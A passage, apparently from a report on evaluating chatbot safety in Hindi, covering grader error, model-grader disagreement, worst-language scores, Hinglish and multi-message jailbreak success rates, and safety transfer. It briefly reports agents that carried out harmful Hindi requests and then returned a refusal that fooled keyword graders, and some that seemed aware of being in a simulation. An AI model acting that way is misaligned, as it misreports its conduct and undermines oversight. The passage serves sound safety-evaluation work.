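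r = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the Hindi column this gives (0.087 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 14 percent, which is the true rate. But to estimate s, people have to read Hindi responses and find the harmful ones. If they checked 250 responses, only about 35 would be harmful. The estimate of s would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the corrected failure rate could be from about 10 to 21 percent. Human grading of a small sample is useful, but it may not show which language is safer.

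A joint exercise by government institutes gives real figures for disagreement in Hindi. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two models as agents, meaning that the models could use software tools to carry out a task. Each language had 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. People graded the results, as did two other models, C and D. The table shows how often each model grader disagreed with people about whether the agent had passed:

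| Grader and type of task | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, fraud | 10% | 27% |
| Model C, leaks | 20% | 25% |
| Model D, fraud | 14% | 44% |
| Model D, leaks | 34% | 52% |

The French team described the rates in English as very similar to those in French. Model D's high rates in Hindi are unsurprising, because its developer says the model supports only English. Some of the gap between languages may come from the annotators rather than the models, because different institutes graded different languages, and Seah and colleagues note that some annotators called cases undecidable more readily than others.

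In Hindi the model graders were generally more lenient than people. People passed about 37 percent of the Hindi runs. If model C had disagreed with people only by passing runs they failed, it would have passed about 63 percent. The actual figure was probably lower, because model C would also have failed some runs that people passed.

Graders can also be lenient in languages with more data. The Japanese team found that grading by model C raised one agent's pass rate on malicious tasks by 16 points in English and 14 in Japanese. In Mandarin, both graders were stricter than people. Testers therefore have to measure the grader's errors in Hindi rather than apply a standard correction for all non-English languages.

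Grading, as well as sampling, limits what the perfect scores in *Inspect India Evals* establish. The grader first checks for keywords and sends unclear cases to Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models under test. In the joint exercise, some agents carried out a Hindi request and then returned a refusal. A grader that checked only for refusal words would have marked those runs as safe.

### Averages and the worst language

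Companies often combine languages into an average, which can hide a poor result in one of them. Yong and colleagues recalculated the 2023 results for ten languages, described in the previous section, to show each model's worst language as well. The scores are percentages of harmless responses:

| Model | Average | Worst language | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 81.7 |
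| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 63.5 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 36.8 |

More than four in five of Vicuna's responses in Bengali were harmful, although its average of 69.3 suggests a mediocre but usable model. Ranking models by their worst language instead of their average also changes which one looks best. ChatGPT had the highest average, but PaLM 2 had the highest worst-language score and was slightly safer than ChatGPT in Hindi.

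If a test included Hindi, the worst-language score gives a Hindi speaker a minimum for the measured Hindi score, which the average does not. But this minimum may be far below the Hindi score, as it was for Vicuna. It also depends on which languages the developer tested, and leaving out a difficult one can raise it. Llama 2 had no scores in Arabic or Bengali, the two languages other than Hindi in which Vicuna did worst.

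Worst-language scores also exaggerate differences when samples are small. If a model is 95 percent safe in each of 20 languages and a tester uses 100 prompts per language, the lowest score will typically be about 91 percent by chance alone. A score for Hindi, published with the number of prompts, would avoid all of these problems.

### Whether the test resembles ordinary use

Safety tests seldom include romanised or mixed Hindi. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and gave 18 a zero for dialects and code-mixing. Only three made such variation central. Two were for Singapore, and the third, CSRT, covered attacks that mix languages within a sentence. Mustafa and Wu found no comparable benchmark for South Asia.

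CSRT's mixed-language attacks succeeded 46.7 percent more often than attacks in English alone. The success rate rose as the attackers combined more languages, so the result may overstate the risk from ordinary Hinglish, which usually mixes two. CSRT also tested a defence that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and it blocked 97.9 percent of harmless mixed-language questions. A developer who tested that filter only on harmful prompts could conclude that it made Hinglish safe, without noticing that it made the chatbot nearly useless to people who write that way.

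The Hindi used in the joint exercise was partly realistic. Its translators kept some English words, replaced a Kenyan mobile payment service with an Indian one, and sometimes changed references to international bank account numbers to UPI. The agents still replied in very formal Hindi, and some seemed to realise that they were in a simulation. One agent failed a task because it translated Hindi names into English when the software was searching for the original spelling. Such a failure is better evidence about competence than about willingness to do harm, but the pass rates combine the two. An agent that could not complete a harmless task counted as failing, so a 37 percent pass rate does not mean that 63 percent of runs were harmful.

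Safety tests also often leave out conversations of several messages. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which recent commercial models resisted most single requests translated into African languages. When attackers spread a request over several messages, the models gave harmful responses 42 to 71 percent of the time. The auditors suggest that a lack of multi-message safety data in these languages may help explain the weakness. But they add that such attacks work about as well in English, which has far more data, so missing data cannot be the whole explanation. A company that tests Hindi only with single messages could miss a weakness that its model has in every language.

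### The case for relying on transfer and averages

A developer might reply that full tests in every language are too expensive and largely unnecessary, because safety training carries over from one language to another. There is good evidence that it does. The government institutes' ten-language exercise, described in the previous section, did not include Hindi, but *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models stayed within roughly 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language tested. In the later test of agents, the Hindi pass rate was about three percentage points below the English one, a difference of about nine runs out of 312 that could easily be chance. Recent system-card results also suggest that leading chatbots refuse most harmful requests in Hindi.

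Transfer may also mean a developer needs less Hindi training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, several of which improved safety across languages with few or no examples in the weaker ones. One study on Hindi translated examples of preferred and rejected answers and discarded the poor translations. The remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

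An average failure rate across languages can also be estimated more precisely than the rate in any one language. Suppose a developer tests 20 prompts in each of 50 languages and finds no failures. With 95 percent confidence, the 1,000 prompts together show that the average failure rate is at most 0.3 percent. This is valuable evidence about the model as a whole, but the 20 Hindi prompts show only that the rate in Hindi is at most 13.9 percent. A model that failed on 13.9 percent of Hindi requests and never failed in the other 49 languages would have an average failure rate of 0.28 percent, which is still below the 0.3 percent limit.

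The transfer results are also only partly reassuring. If 90 percent of a model's English responses are acceptable, a result 10 to 15 percent lower means unacceptable responses are about twice as common. Vij and colleagues found protection weakest against jailbreaks. They also say testers should rewrite prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, so their results provide little evidence about harms specific to one society.

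Later changes to a model can undo transfer. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which training a safe model further on harmless data in a new language weakened its safeguards. An Indian company that adapts an open model to Hindi therefore has to test its own version rather than rely on the original developer's safety results.

Transfer from English is a good reason to make Hindi tests smaller, but not to omit them. For harms that English training already covers, a developer could use a few hundred independent Hindi prompts to check whether refusals have carried over. It could then spend most of its budget for native writers on caste abuse, local fraud and Hinglish, where English results are least informative.

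### Who asks for results by language

Several researchers have proposed reporting rules. Mustafa and Wu want benchmark results published for each language by default. Onuoha and colleagues want any company that makes a claim about a particular language to state how many items it used, where they came from and who checked them. They also suggest that conferences consider requiring a table of these details from anyone who submits a multilingual dataset.

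These recommendations are not binding. Mustafa and Wu say only that regulators' requirements "may better reflect" how people use AI if those requirements take account of differences between languages. Neither paper examines whether any law, code or technical standard already requires results by language, so such a requirement may exist.

A buyer can ask for the details in any case. A more informative announcement, with invented figures, might read: "The chatbot gave harmful answers to 6 of 1,000 Hindi prompts. Native speakers wrote all the prompts, 400 of them in Latin letters. People graded every answer. The chatbot also refused 12 of 500 harmless requests." The hospital could compare those figures with another supplier's if both suppliers had used the same prompts and definition of harm.
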